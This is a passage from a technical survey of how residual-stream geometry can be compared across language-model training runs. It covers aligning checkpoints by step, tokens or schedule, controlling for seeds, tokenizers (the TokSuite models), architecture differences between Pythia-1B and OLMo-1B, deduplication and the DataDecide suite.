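This is a stronger replication than another analysis of Pythia would be, because the weights, architecture, corpus and tokenizer are all new, but each starting condition had only one full run. The group also trained three seeds per condition to 10 billion tokens, but used them to check the similarity between layers, not the effective rank.

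Cheng and colleagues do not report the initial collapse, possibly because they saved checkpoints only every 2,000 steps. With 96 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, their first checkpoint comes after 0.4 billion tokens. That is fewer tokens than Pythia has processed by step 256, but many more weight updates. Whether they should have seen the collapse depends on whether the number of tokens or the number of updates determines its timing.

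### Which checkpoints correspond?

To show that a geometric pattern belongs to one stage of training, a study needs a rule for matching stages across runs. It also needs a checkpoint from step 0, enough later checkpoints to see the pattern appear and fade, and several runs in which this happens at corresponding points. If the timing varies between runs, averaging them at each step can erase a brief dip, so it is better to look at the individual curves first.

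There are four obvious ways to align two runs:

- By step, which matches the number of weight updates but not the amount of text.
- By tokens seen, which matches exposure to text but not the number of updates.
- By loss on the same held-out text, which matches performance. The loss must be per byte or character if the tokenizers differ, and a brief rise in loss can make the match ambiguous.
- By fraction of the learning-rate schedule, which matches how large the updates are relative to their peak.

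A Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens. The OLMo 2 7B run covered about 4 trillion tokens in about 950,000 steps, or roughly 4.2 million tokens per step. To find the OLMo step that matches a Pythia step by tokens, we therefore halve the Pythia step number. To match by fraction of the run, we divide the Pythia step number by 143,000, the total for that run, and multiply by 950,000. Both results are approximate, and the nearest public checkpoint may be some distance from the calculated step.

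| Pythia step | Tokens seen | Fraction of run | OLMo 2 7B step, same tokens | OLMo 2 7B step, same fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% | 256 | 3,400 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% | 500 | 6,600 |
| 16,000 | 34 billion | 11% | 8,000 | 106,000 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% | 71,500 | 950,000 |

The choice of how to match checkpoints matters most at the end of training. A fully trained Pythia model has trained on as many tokens as OLMo 2 7B at step 71,500, when the OLMo run is 7.5 percent complete. If both models had a cosine schedule ending at 10 percent of the peak rate, Pythia's learning rate would have reached its minimum, while OLMo's would still be about 99 percent of its peak. A difference in effective rank between these checkpoints could therefore come from the learning rate alone.

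Matching checkpoints by fraction of the run works poorly near the start, because warm-up takes up different shares of different runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1 to 5 percent of all steps as the typical warm-up for pretraining, which would be 1,430 to 7,150 steps in a run of Pythia's length. A researcher could match checkpoints during warm-up by the fraction of warm-up completed, and later checkpoints by the fraction of the remaining schedule completed.

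All Pythia sizes have the same batch size and number of steps, so aligning checkpoints by step, by tokens or by fraction of the run gives identical results. Finding a phase at the same step in ten Pythia models therefore doesn't show whether its timing depends on the step, the number of tokens or the fraction of the run.

Data order can also shift the timing of training phases. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained 14M-parameter models on the same data in four different orders. The models passed through the same phases, as defined by a hidden Markov model like the one in PolyPythias, but spent different amounts of time in each. Two runs can therefore be in different phases at the same step and token counts.

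### A phase of learning or a phase of the schedule?

In a standard run, the learning rate rises during warm-up and then decays, commonly along a cosine curve:

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π(t − T_w)/(T − T_w)))

When the learning rate warms up and then decays on a fixed schedule, the step number determines both how much the model has trained and its learning rate. If the effective rank collapses in the first 1,000 steps, the cause could be an early stage of learning or the small but growing updates. A late fall in effective rank could come from rare words separating or from the shrinking updates. Ten more seeds with the same schedule would make the timing more certain but would not distinguish between these explanations.

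Several early changes in Pythia fall in this ambiguous period. If warm-up lasts 1,430 steps, the jump that Song and colleagues reported would happen while the learning rate rises from 18 to 36 percent of its peak. Previous-token heads would emerge around step 1,000, also during warm-up.

There are some hints about what causes these phases. They appear in Li and colleagues' small model without a learning-rate schedule, since its equations use a constant rate. After warm-up, the learning rate only decays, which would not by itself make the rank rise and then fall, let alone rise again late in the OLMo 2 7B run. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), the representations of a model trained on time series collapsed and re-expanded when training started from random weights, but seemed to skip the collapse when it started from weights trained on language. If both runs had the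 same warm-up, warm-up alone was not enough to cause the collapse, which would instead be part of how the model moves away from random weights.

The training recipe can affect geometry. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style models with varied hyperparameters and measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised this rank. Runs whose learning rate decayed to 10 percent of its peak had a somewhat higher rank but worse loss than runs whose rate decayed to 0 or 1 percent. The effective rank of the last layer's activations varied less, so these results can't be applied directly to the phases that Li and colleagues found.

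Runs trained on more tokens also had a higher rank, but Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed, so those runs had larger batches too. This is the alignment problem again, because we can't separate the effect of more text from that of larger batches.

Another result suggests that a late fall in rank can be specific to a recipe. In Pythia-14M, the unembedding's effective rank dropped sharply near the end of training while the loss got worse. The group also trained a 14M OLMo-style model to match Pythia's configuration, except that its attention and feedforward layers ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither change occurred in that model, and the group suspects that the parallel design contributes to both. With only one run of each model, the difference could also come from the seed, or from the corpus if the group downloaded Pythia-14M before EleutherAI replaced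 that model in February 2026.

A clean test would vary the schedule and keep everything else fixed. The warm-up–stable–decay schedule suits this, because it holds the learning rate constant for most of training and can start the decay at any checkpoint. A minimal version has four runs with the same seed:

| Run | Warm-up | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 steps | Constant rate |
| B | 4,000 steps | Constant rate |
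| C | Branches from A | Decay starts at 50 billion tokens |
| D | Branches from A | Decay starts at 150 billion tokens |

Runs A and B test whether the collapse is caused by the learning-rate schedule or is a phase of learning. If it ends when warm-up ends in both runs, regardless of the loss at that point, the schedule controls it. If it ends at the same loss in both, it is more likely a phase of learning. The runs should be compared by loss because B's slower warm-up also slows learning, so the collapse should last longer in B under either explanation.

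Runs A, C and D test whether the compression requires decay. If the rank falls in A too, decay is not necessary. If it falls only in C and D, soon after each decay begins, the schedule causes the late phase. C and D take little compute because they start from A's saved weights, but this also means they don't count as separate seeds. The whole set would need repeating with several seeds, and C and D should follow A closely until they branch.

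*Taming Curvature* (2026) removed warm-up altogether from a Llama-style model whose standard version had 2,000 warm-up steps, and the new version trained about as well. But the new version also started with fewer layers and added more during training, which changes the residual stream directly. A low constant learning rate from the first step would be a simpler control. Starting at the full rate might itself alter the representations, since *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that warm-up limits unstable shifts in them.

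### Six seeds in each of three architectures

No study of the geometric phases has repeated full runs with different seeds. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used a design that would suit such a study in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, although they studied only the models' predictions. They trained a Pythia-type transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model (a modern recurrent network), each with the same six seeds. The models have 130M to 169M parameters and use the same tokenizer. For a given seed, all three architectures were trained on the same sequences at the same steps.

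This allows paired comparisons of architectures within each seed, as with the MultiBERTs, except that only the data order matches, not the initial weights. The six seeds also show how much each architecture varies across seeds.

The group tested how well simple statistics predict the log-probability that a model assigns to a word. For about 78,000 words in sentences absent from the training data, they fitted

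log p(word) ≈ b₀ + b₁U + b₂F + b₃S

where U is the log-probability of the word by its frequency alone, F its log-probability given the four preceding words, and S its similarity in meaning to the context. In the first phase, b₁ rose sharply, so the models relied increasingly on word frequency. In the second, b₁ fell and b₂ rose. In the third, the changes slowed. The same sequence appeared in all three architectures, in the Pythia models up to 12B and in Stanford's GPT-2 runs.

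Neither steps nor tokens explained the timing well. The models trained on OpenWebText, which used about 0.5 million tokens per step, generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, which used 2 million. Measuring in tokens instead of steps would widen the gap. The suites also differ in corpus and schedule, so it is unclear what determines the timing. Larger Pythia models tended to enter the phases earlier, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes entered them later.

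From step 80 onward, the predictions of any two of the new models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. Some of this agreement is expected because all the models learn which words are common, and word frequency is a strong predictor throughout. All six seeds of each architecture showed the phases. If we treat the seeds as independent draws, the 95% lower bound on the share of runs that show the phases is 0.61 for each architecture.

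Mamba and RWKV go through the same sequence of behavioral phases without attention, which suggests that attention is not necessary for these phases. The three architectures may still have different internal representations, because two models can raise the probability of common words with different directions in the stream, or with streams of different effective rank. Li and colleagues' link between expansion and short word sequences makes it plausible that the geometry changes similarly in all three, but they tested that link only in Pythia.

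All three architectures in the 18 new runs have a residual stream, and each run has 73 public checkpoints. Measuring effective rank at those checkpoints would show whether collapse and expansion recur across seeds and architectures, and whether they coincide with the changes in b₁ and b₂. The runs end after 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, which is equivalent to the first 1,000 steps of Pythia's training. That is probably too early for the compression phase, so testing whether it recurs would require longer runs.

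## Fourteen models that differ only in tokenizer

Michaelov and colleagues trained three architectures with one tokenizer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) used the opposite design, training 14 models with the same architecture but different tokenizers. This design tests the effect of the tokenizer, which comparisons between public model families usually leave uncontrolled.

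The tokenizer matters for residual-stream comparisons because it determines which vectors exist in the first place. It sets:

- How many positions a text has. In English, Llama-3.2's tokenizer averages 1.26 tokens per word. ByT5's, which cuts text into single bytes, averages 4.40.
- Where those positions fall, and so how much text the model has read at each one.
- What the first token is, which is where massive activations usually occur.
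- How often each token occurs. Gemma-2's vocabulary has several variants of "hello", so each is rarer than one shared token would be.
- How large the embedding table is. The 14 vocabularies range from 259 tokens to about 256,000. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, note that this alone moves the models' total size from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

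### One word in two tokenizers

At the start of a text, Llama-3.2's tokenizer encodes the word "doctor" as one token, while the tokenizer of Comma, another open model, splits it into "do" and "ctor".

| Text read so far | Llama-3.2 | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| "do" | No vector | Vector at "do" |
| "doctor" | Vector at "doctor" | Vector at "ctor" |

Only the second row has a vector in both models. Matching the two streams by position number would instead pair "doctor" with "do", where the Comma model has not yet processed the rest of the word.

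Even the vectors in the second row are not equivalent at every depth. Before the first block, the Llama vector identifies the whole word, while the Comma vector is only the embedding of "ctor". Attention has to bring in information about "do" from the previous position. A feature for occupations could therefore appear a few layers later in the Comma model only because the model must first combine the two tokens.

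*TokDrift* (2025) found a similar effect within single models. It changed the tokens in program code without changing what the code does, for example by altering names or spacing, and compared the hidden states at the last token of each changed sequence. Their cosine similarity was almost 0 at the input layer and rose with depth.

Massive activations are another problem when the input has no special start-of-text token. In the Llama model, "doctor" is then the first token and probably carries them. In the Comma model, they would occur at "do" and leave "ctor" mostly unaffected. Placing the word later in a sentence avoids this.

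### What the 14 models share

All 14 models use the Llama-3.2-1B architecture, with about a billion parameters outside the embeddings. Their corpus is 40 percent English and 15 percent each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, and every model was trained on the documents in the same order.

Altıntaş and colleagues merged the 14 vocabularies into one "super vocabulary" and drew a random vector for every entry. They initialized each model's embeddings with the vectors for its own tokens, so a token that appears in two vocabularies starts from the same vector in both models. The other layers also start from shared weights, so the models begin with the same native axes, unlike runs with different seeds.

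In the main runs, each model trained for 100,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens. The amount of text therefore varied, from 100 GB for ByT5 to 279 GB for Comma, 452 GB for Llama-3.2 and 477 GB for XGLM. Altıntaş and colleagues fixed the number of tokens because fixing the amount of text would have required different numbers of steps. They also trained four models on matched text, where Comma needed 161,938 steps and Llama-3.2 needed 100,000. Two tokenizers that compress text differently cannot match in both steps and text at the same batch size, so models designed to differ only in tokenizer also differ in at least one of these.

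The paper labels these models' loss curves as bits per byte but describes dividing the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which gives a different quantity. Anyone matching the models by loss should therefore recompute it per byte.

### How large are the differences in behaviour?

*TokSuite* contains no study of internal activations. Its benchmark starts with simple questions that most of the models answer correctly and alters them with typos, missing accents, unusual characters and other changes, for a total of about 5,000 items. The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

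drop = (original accuracy − altered accuracy) / original accuracy

The average drop was 0.24. The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer had the smallest drop, 0.17, although it also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions. The other 13 models had drops of 0.22 to 0.27. Decorative Unicode letters caused an average drop of 0.53, but only 0.11 for XGLM, whose tokenizer first converts such letters into ordinary ones.

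Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer is the dominant influence on robustness. Their seed check makes this less certain for the average score. Three Llama-3.2 runs with different initial weights had average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, a standard deviation of 0.015. The standard deviation across the 13 tokenizers other than TokenMonster is only slightly higher, at 0.019, so much of the ranking of those 13 could come from the initial weights. XGLM's result on Unicode letters is a much clearer tokenizer effect, since the three Llama-3.2 runs all scored between 0.58 and 0.60.

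Lopardo and colleagues later tested the same models on a wider range of benchmarks. Average performance differed by up to 4.5 percentage points. There seems to be no published study of the models' residual streams.

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut measured the effect more precisely in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (October 2026). They trained 123 models, most with 1.27 billion parameters, using 54 tokenizers, and calculated the loss in bits per byte on the same sentences in 31 languages. In every language, the loss varied more between tokenizers than between seeds.

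The paper also compares 25 pairs of tokenizers that differ in one design choice. One such choice is whether to build the vocabulary by merging frequent pairs of symbols (BPE) or by pruning a large initial vocabulary (UnigramLM). Switching from BPE to UnigramLM raised the average loss by about 0.03 bits per byte, or 27 times the standard deviation between seeds. The difference between same-recipe runs can therefore be much smaller than the difference to expect between two models with different tokenizers. But in 7 of the 25 pairs, the difference was within the range expected from seeds alone.

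The seeds in this study changed only the initial weights, so the baseline would probably have been larger if the data order had varied too. The models were also trained on different amounts of text, and matching the amount reversed one of the 25 comparisons. Because the study measured loss, it can't show how far the models' representations differed.

### Arithmetic as a direct test of the stream

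Small models trained on arithmetic provide more direct evidence. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained transformers with four blocks and probed the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the answer. If the answer was a single token, the stream at layer 3 encoded all three of its digits. If the model wrote the answer one digit at a time, starting with the units, the stream encoded only the units digit.

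This makes sense because a model that writes one digit at a time can calculate the later digits at later positions. A researcher who probed only the equals sign might conclude that the second model had not learned to calculate the other two digits, although it may calculate them at those later positions.

The tokenizer can also affect whether a representation forms. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models to add six-digit numbers. When the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, the models learned representations that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and a probe could recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from them. This pattern did not appear when the tokenizer made most six-digit numbers single tokens. Someone comparing the two kinds of model could mistake this effect for a difference between seeds or architectures.

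### What the usual repairs hide

The most common ways to compare models with different tokenizers are to take the last token of each word, average over a word or sentence, or match tokens by their character position in the text.

The last token of a word is a reasonable default place to compare models that read from left to right, because both models have then read the same text. This leaves out everything that happens at earlier pieces of the word. A token can also carry information about the text that follows it. If a tokenizer would always encode "doctors" as one token, a separate "doctor" token implies that the next letter is not an "s". A byte-level model doesn't have this information when it reaches the "r".

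Averaging gives one vector per word or sentence, however many tokens it has. *DEPART* (2026) averages over sentences because different tokenizations can't be matched token by token, and it describes last-token vectors as unstable on short sentences. Averaging has drawbacks even within words. In analogy tests such as "king − man + woman", *Model Internal Sleuthing* got markedly better results from whole-word vectors than from averages of word pieces.

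Averages also look more alike as texts get longer. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's vector as a shared mean μ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Averaging reduces the noise but not the mean, so for two unrelated texts of m and n tokens,

expected cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖²

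In their simulation, σ was 1, d was 4,096 and μ had a length of 10, so ρ was about 41. The expected cosine between two unrelated ten-word sentences is then 0.24 if each has about 13 tokens, as with Llama-3.2's tokenizer, and 0.52 if each has 44, as with ByT5's. The byte-level model would seem to represent the sentences as twice as similar, even though the token vectors are random apart from their shared mean.

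The effect is large in practice. Mitra and Kumar compared how four code models internally represent Python programs and the same programs in other languages. The ratio of token counts explained 52 to 75 percent of the variance in how close the other languages seemed to be to Python.

A good match between whole-text vectors also doesn't guarantee that inserting one at a single position will affect a model's output. Cárdenas Piepereit trained networks to translate one model's question vectors into another's. For three pairs of models with different tokenizers, the translated vector matched the correct question out of 20 candidates 45 to 50 percent of the time. But inserting it at the last position of a prompt detectably changed the output in only one pair.

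The third repair, matching by character position, keeps only the places where both tokenizers end a token at the same character. It needs no averaging, and both models have processed the same text at each place. But for ByT5 and Llama-3.2 on English text, it keeps only about 29 percent of ByT5's positions. For two subword tokenizers, it drops the places where their token boundaries differ, and rare words probably lose the most positions.

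Measures such as CKA can then compare the matched positions, but they need many positions. Mitra and Kumar matched tokens with the same spelling in English and French sentences, requiring at least three per sentence pair, and found an average CKA of 0.9997 in Mistral-7B. They consider this evidence of genuine convergence. However, three random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so even two unrelated sets of three have nearly the same geometry and a CKA close to 1. Massive activations at a shared first token could also bring CKA close to 1.

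A shuffled baseline helps detect this problem. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models trained separately on different languages by pairing tokens from words that are translations of each other. The last-layer CKA between the English and Spanish models was 0.83 for the correct pairs and 0.26 for shuffled ones. Only the excess over the shuffled score is evidence that the models represent the same words in similar ways.

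All three repairs can remove patterns tied to single positions. A previous-token head attends from "ctor" to "do" in a model that splits "doctor", but from "doctor" to the preceding word in a model that doesn't. Massive activations can occur on line breaks, but the mBERT and XGLM tokenizers replace line breaks with spaces, so their models have no such positions. It is therefore best to look for these patterns in each model separately before alignment.

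### Feeding one model another model's split

A difference between two models with different tokenizers can come from how the current text is split or from the models' weights. Giving a single model several splits of the same text can separate these two causes, and most vocabularies allow it. For example, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model that normally receives "revolution" as one token could also receive it as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution".

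Llama-3.2 and Comma are a good pair for such a test because *TokSuite* includes versions of both that were trained on the same text. The comparison would use the vectors at the ends of words, with a Procrustes alignment fitted on other texts for each step:

1. Let both models read the text in their own tokens, and measure the distance D₁ between their vectors.
2. Give the Llama-3.2 model the text in Comma's pieces, wherever its vocabulary contains them, and measure the distance D₂ to the same Comma vectors.
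3. Measure the distance D₃ between two Llama-3.2 runs with different initial weights, both using their normal tokens.

D₁ − D₂ estimates the direct effect of the split, and D₂ − D₃ estimates the remaining difference beyond what initial weights alone produce. With invented distances of D₁ = 0.40, D₂ = 0.28 and D₃ = 0.15, the split would account for 0.12 and the remaining difference would be 0.13. That remainder includes whatever the models learned differently because of their tokenizers, so it is not a pure model effect.

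The main weakness is that unusual splits are unfamiliar to the model. Steger and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on normal splits lost 29.8 percent of its accuracy on random ones. An 8-billion-parameter model lost 11.5 points on letter-based puzzles, but only 1 to 5 points on six general benchmarks. D₂ could therefore even exceed D₁. As a control, one could run the Llama-3.2 model on random splits with the same number of pieces as Comma's. If Comma's splits bring the Llama model no closer to the Comma model than random splits do, the test provides no evidence that the particular split matters.

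The test is also limited to splits that the model's vocabulary allows. Llama-3.2's vocabulary can encode "doctor" as six single-byte tokens, but ByT5's has no token for the whole word.

A simpler check uses only sentences that both tokenizers split into the same tokens. Each position in one model then has a counterpart in the other, and neither model receives unfamiliar input. Any difference on these sentences must come from the weights. However, the sentences will mostly consist of common words, on which the two models may be most similar.

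## Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B: what equal size leaves uncontrolled

Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B use almost the same tokenizer, unlike most pairs of equal-size public models, so they are a good pair for seeing what else can differ between two models with about a billion parameters. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on both models but compared only checkpoints from the same run, so that differences in tokenizer or data could not explain the changes they found.

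Ai2 has used the name OLMo for several generations of models. The table covers the first OLMo-1B, from February 2024, which is described in *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024). The Pythia-1B figures come from Biderman and colleagues.

| Property | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B (February 2024) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 16 | 16 | Yes |
| Width | 2,048 | 2,048 | Yes |
| Context length | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens | Yes |
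| Attention heads per block | 8, with 256 dimensions each | 16, with 128 dimensions each | No |
| Normalization of layer inputs | LayerNorm with learned gain and bias | LayerNorm with no learned values | Partly |
| Block layout | Attention and feedforward in parallel | Attention first, then feedforward | No |
| Feedforward layer | Ungated, with biases | Gated, without biases | No |
| Position encoding | Rotary, on a quarter of each head's dimensions | Rotary, on all dimensions | Partly |
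| Tokenizer | GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX plus a few masking tokens | Nearly |
| Vocabulary, with padding | 50,304 | 50,304 | Yes |
| Embedding and readout | Two matrices | One shared matrix | No |
| Corpus | The Pile | Dolma | No |
| Tokens seen | 300 billion | 2 or 3 trillion | No |
| Tokens per step | 2.1 million | 4.2 million | No |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | No |
| Decay to 10% of peak | Cosine | Linear | No |

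Groeneveld and colleagues list 2 trillion training tokens for OLMo-1B, while Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B* lists 3 trillion. Groeneveld and colleagues' paper also gives two lengths for the warm-up, 2,000 steps in a table and 5,000 in the text. Warm-up would therefore end after either 8 or 21 billion tokens, a difference that matters for any study of early training.

### Later models called OLMo

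Later OLMo models differ from Pythia-1B in more rows. According to Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the April 2024 version doubled the context length and capped the values that enter attention. OLMo 2 then changed much more:

- It normalizes each layer's output instead of its input, and also the attention queries and keys.
- It uses RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates but, unlike LayerNorm, does not subtract their mean.
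- It has a larger vocabulary, a new corpus and a different base for its rotary encoding.
- Its training no longer applies weight decay to the embeddings.

Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B* lists the same width and the same number of blocks and heads as the first OLMo-1B, so these figures show none of the changes between the two models. The final weights of OLMo 2 7B, 13B and 32B are averages of several runs of the last training stage, so they are not a checkpoint of any single run. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* notes that Olmo 3 inherited its output normalization from OLMo 2, so a pattern missing from both models does not count as two independent negative results.

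Bayazit and colleagues' careful study leaves it unclear which version of OLMo-1B they used. They cite the 2024 paper but use a checkpoint at 2 billion tokens. The first version has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or 4.2 billion tokens, so they may have used a later release.

### What the parameter count includes

The two models differ in how many parameters they have and in how those parameters are allocated. EleutherAI's *pythia 12b* model card gives exact counts for all the original Pythia sizes. For OLMo-1B, we can calculate the count from the Hugging Face configuration file of a model derived from it.

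| Model | Total | Embedding and readout | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1.01 billion | 0.21 billion | 0.81 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 1.18 billion | 0.10 billion | 1.07 billion |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.41 billion | 0.21 billion | 1.21 billion |

For a model of width d, the attention layer in each block has about 4d² parameters. Pythia's feedforward layer has two matrices and 8d² parameters, while OLMo-1B's gated layer has a third matrix and 12d². With L blocks, this gives 12Ld² for Pythia and 16Ld² for OLMo-1B. All three of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same width, but Pythia-1.4B has 24 blocks and the other two have 16. The total number of parameters in OLMo-1B's blocks is therefore closer to that of Pythia-1.4B than to that of Pythia-1B.

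Parameter counts are even less informative for small models. Pythia-14M has a residual stream width of 128, and over 90 percent of its parameters are in the embedding and readout matrices. Ai2's 14M configuration, in the DataDecide suite described below, has a width of 192 and uses one matrix for both embedding and readout. Its blocks contain about four times as many parameters as those of Pythia-14M.

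Designers can also trade width against depth. A block's parameter count grows with the square of the width, so halving the width leaves room for four times as many blocks. DataDecide's 20M model has a narrower stream than its 16M model (192 coordinates compared with 208) because it has 16 blocks instead of 8. A narrower stream lowers the maximum effective rank and makes random directions more similar, with a typical cosine of 0.09 at width 128 and 0.07 at width 192. For comparing such statistics, matching width is therefore more important than matching parameter count.

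### Which findings each mismatch could produce

Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B have the same width and depth, so those can't explain a difference between their streams. Most of the other rows could.

The two kinds of LayerNorm affect findings about single coordinates. Puccetti and colleagues identified BERT's outlier coordinates by their large normalization parameters. OLMo-1B has no such parameters, so a search by that criterion would find nothing, even if its activations had outliers. Normalization also affects training. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that replacing OLMo's LayerNorm with RMSNorm improved performance, probably because the LayerNorm caused many gradient spikes. The change to RMSNorm both added a learned gain and removed mean subtraction, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

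Block layout can shift the depth at which a feature appears. If attention has to gather information before a feedforward layer can process it, OLMo-1B can do both in one block, while Pythia-1B needs two because its attention and feedforward layers run in parallel. A feature might appear later in Pythia-1B for that reason alone. Kulkarni and colleagues suspected that the parallel layout also contributed to the late drop in Pythia-14M's effective rank.

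The feedforward layers could account for differences in massive activations, since gated and ungated layers can produce them in different ways. Pythia's biases add the same vector at every position in every text, which can raise the average similarity between unrelated tokens. However, a model without biases can also learn to produce a nearly constant vector.

OLMo-1B uses the same matrix for embedding and readout, which changes what researchers see when they decode the stream. The readout scores the current token by comparing its embedding with itself, so early layers will tend to decode to that token. Pythia-1B has separate matrices, which need not have this relationship. A study that decodes every layer could report that OLMo-1B retains the current token through more layers, when the difference comes from the readout.

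Differences in attention mostly affect statistics about heads. One previous-token head makes up 12.5 percent of the heads in a Pythia-1B block but 6.25 percent in an OLMo-1B block. Each head can write to a subspace of the stream with at most 256 dimensions in Pythia and 128 in OLMo. Unlike GPT-2, neither model adds a position vector to the stream, but they apply rotary encodings to different shares of each head's dimensions. This difference could affect directions that track a token's position or its distance from another token.

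The corpus can determine which features are worth learning. Web pages make up about 82 percent of Dolma's tokens and code from GitHub another 13 percent. The Pile combines 22 sources, including company e-mails and YouTube subtitles. Ai2 replaced some personal information in Dolma, such as e-mail addresses, with special tokens. A direction that responds to e-mail addresses might therefore form in Pythia-1B but not in OLMo-1B, even if the architectures were identical.

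The models also differ in training length. *Dolma* (2024) notes that OLMo-1B was trained on nearly ten times as many tokens as Pythia. Using an earlier OLMo checkpoint only partly corrects for this, as with OLMo 2 7B, because after 300 billion tokens OLMo-1B has made half as many updates as Pythia-1B and its learning rate is still about 12 times as high.

The fully trained models also differ in ability. Groeneveld and colleagues report average scores on eight benchmarks of 60.4 percent for OLMo-1B and 54.5 percent for Pythia-1B. A residual-stream statistic that tracks prediction quality could differ for this reason alone.

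### If the two models agree or disagree

If both models show a pattern, it does not depend on parallel blocks, a separate readout, the Pile or any other property that only one of them has. This supports universality more than agreement between Pythia and another model with its recipe would, but properties the two models share could still cause the pattern. Both normalize layer inputs with LayerNorm, use rotary position encoding and have nearly the same tokenizer. Both were trained mostly on English text, with Adam or its close variant AdamW. The agreement also gives little evidence of how often the pattern occurs within either recipe, because each model is a single run.

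If only one model shows the pattern, the cause could be the seed or any of the mismatches. Suppose 80 percent of runs of each recipe show the pattern. One run of each would then disagree 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though both recipes produce the pattern equally often.

A recent comparison of larger models shows that such a disagreement can leave its cause unknown. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes on activations to detect hallucinations in Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen, the signal peaked at the first position, with a difference of −0.029 (p = 0.038). In Pythia, it was flat, with a difference of +0.001 (p = 0.989). The paper lists architecture, corpus and post-training as possible causes and states that its data can't separate them. The models also use different tokenizers.

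The two models may not actually disagree. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, a p-value of 0.989 for an effect of 0.001 implies a standard error of more than 0.03, and the gap between the models could easily be due to chance. One significant result and one non-significant result do not establish a difference, so researchers should test the difference between two models directly before looking for its cause.

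### Pythia with and without duplicates

Changing the corpus while keeping the architecture is a better way to test the influence of the data. The deduplicated Pythia models make this possible at all eight original sizes. According to a copy of EleutherAI's project description hosted by Ecosyste.ms, all the original models have the same seed. The standard and deduplicated models of each size should therefore start from the same weights, which a researcher can check by comparing their step-0 checkpoints.

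The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so training began a second pass through it at about step 98,700. The cleanest comparison therefore uses checkpoints up to step 98,000, before the models see repeated documents. Biderman and colleagues suggest comparing checkpoints shortly before and after the boundary to study the effect of repetition.

Removing duplicates also changes the order and packing of the remaining documents, so a difference between the two versions could come from either the content or the order. At 160M, the three data-seed runs of van der Wal and colleagues provide a baseline for the effect of order alone. If the deduplicated model differs from Pythia-160M no more than these runs do, there is no sign that duplicates matter for the pattern.

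*The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) compared the distribution of weights, rather than activations, in the two sets of models and found similar dynamics. Its 14M and 31M models, which it describes as standard, were almost certainly deduplicated ones that EleutherAI had mislabelled. Rivière and Trott examined internal patterns at 14M and found shared timing across both versions of the corpus.

Deduplication can still affect particular abilities. Biderman and colleagues found no clear overall benefit from it, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used the standard models because the deduplicated ones did worse on the task it studied. Each combination of size and corpus has only one run, so this difference could also come from the random seed.

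Removing duplicates is a mild change, since both versions draw on the same sources. Tang and colleagues made a larger change by training two models with the Pythia-160M recipe on DCLM-Baseline, a corpus of filtered web pages. The first, DCLM1234, started from the initial weights of Pythia-160M. It is best compared with Modern1234, a rerun on the Pile with the same initial weights and the same newer software as DCLM1234, rather than with the released Pythia-160M. The second, DCLM1, started from different weights, so comparing it with DCLM1234 shows how much initialization matters on the new corpus. Tang and colleagues used the models to study subliminal learning, but the same pairs would suit a residual-stream study.

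### Twenty-five corpora in DataDecide

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained the largest suite for this purpose, *DataDecide*. It covers 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and 25 corpora, with three seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints. The seed sets both the initial weights and the data order. All three runs are complete at 1B, but at the smaller sizes the second and third runs end early, so a researcher must compare the runs at matching steps.

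The suite adds public 1B models with repeated seeds, which were missing because PolyPythias stops at 410M. These models have the same depth, width and number of heads as OLMo-1B, and there are 75 complete runs, three on each of 25 corpora. Three runs are too few to support a strong claim about one corpus alone. But if the seed causes a similar amount of variation on every corpus, a researcher can pool the variation within all 25 groups. The estimate of seed variation then has 50 degrees of freedom instead of two.

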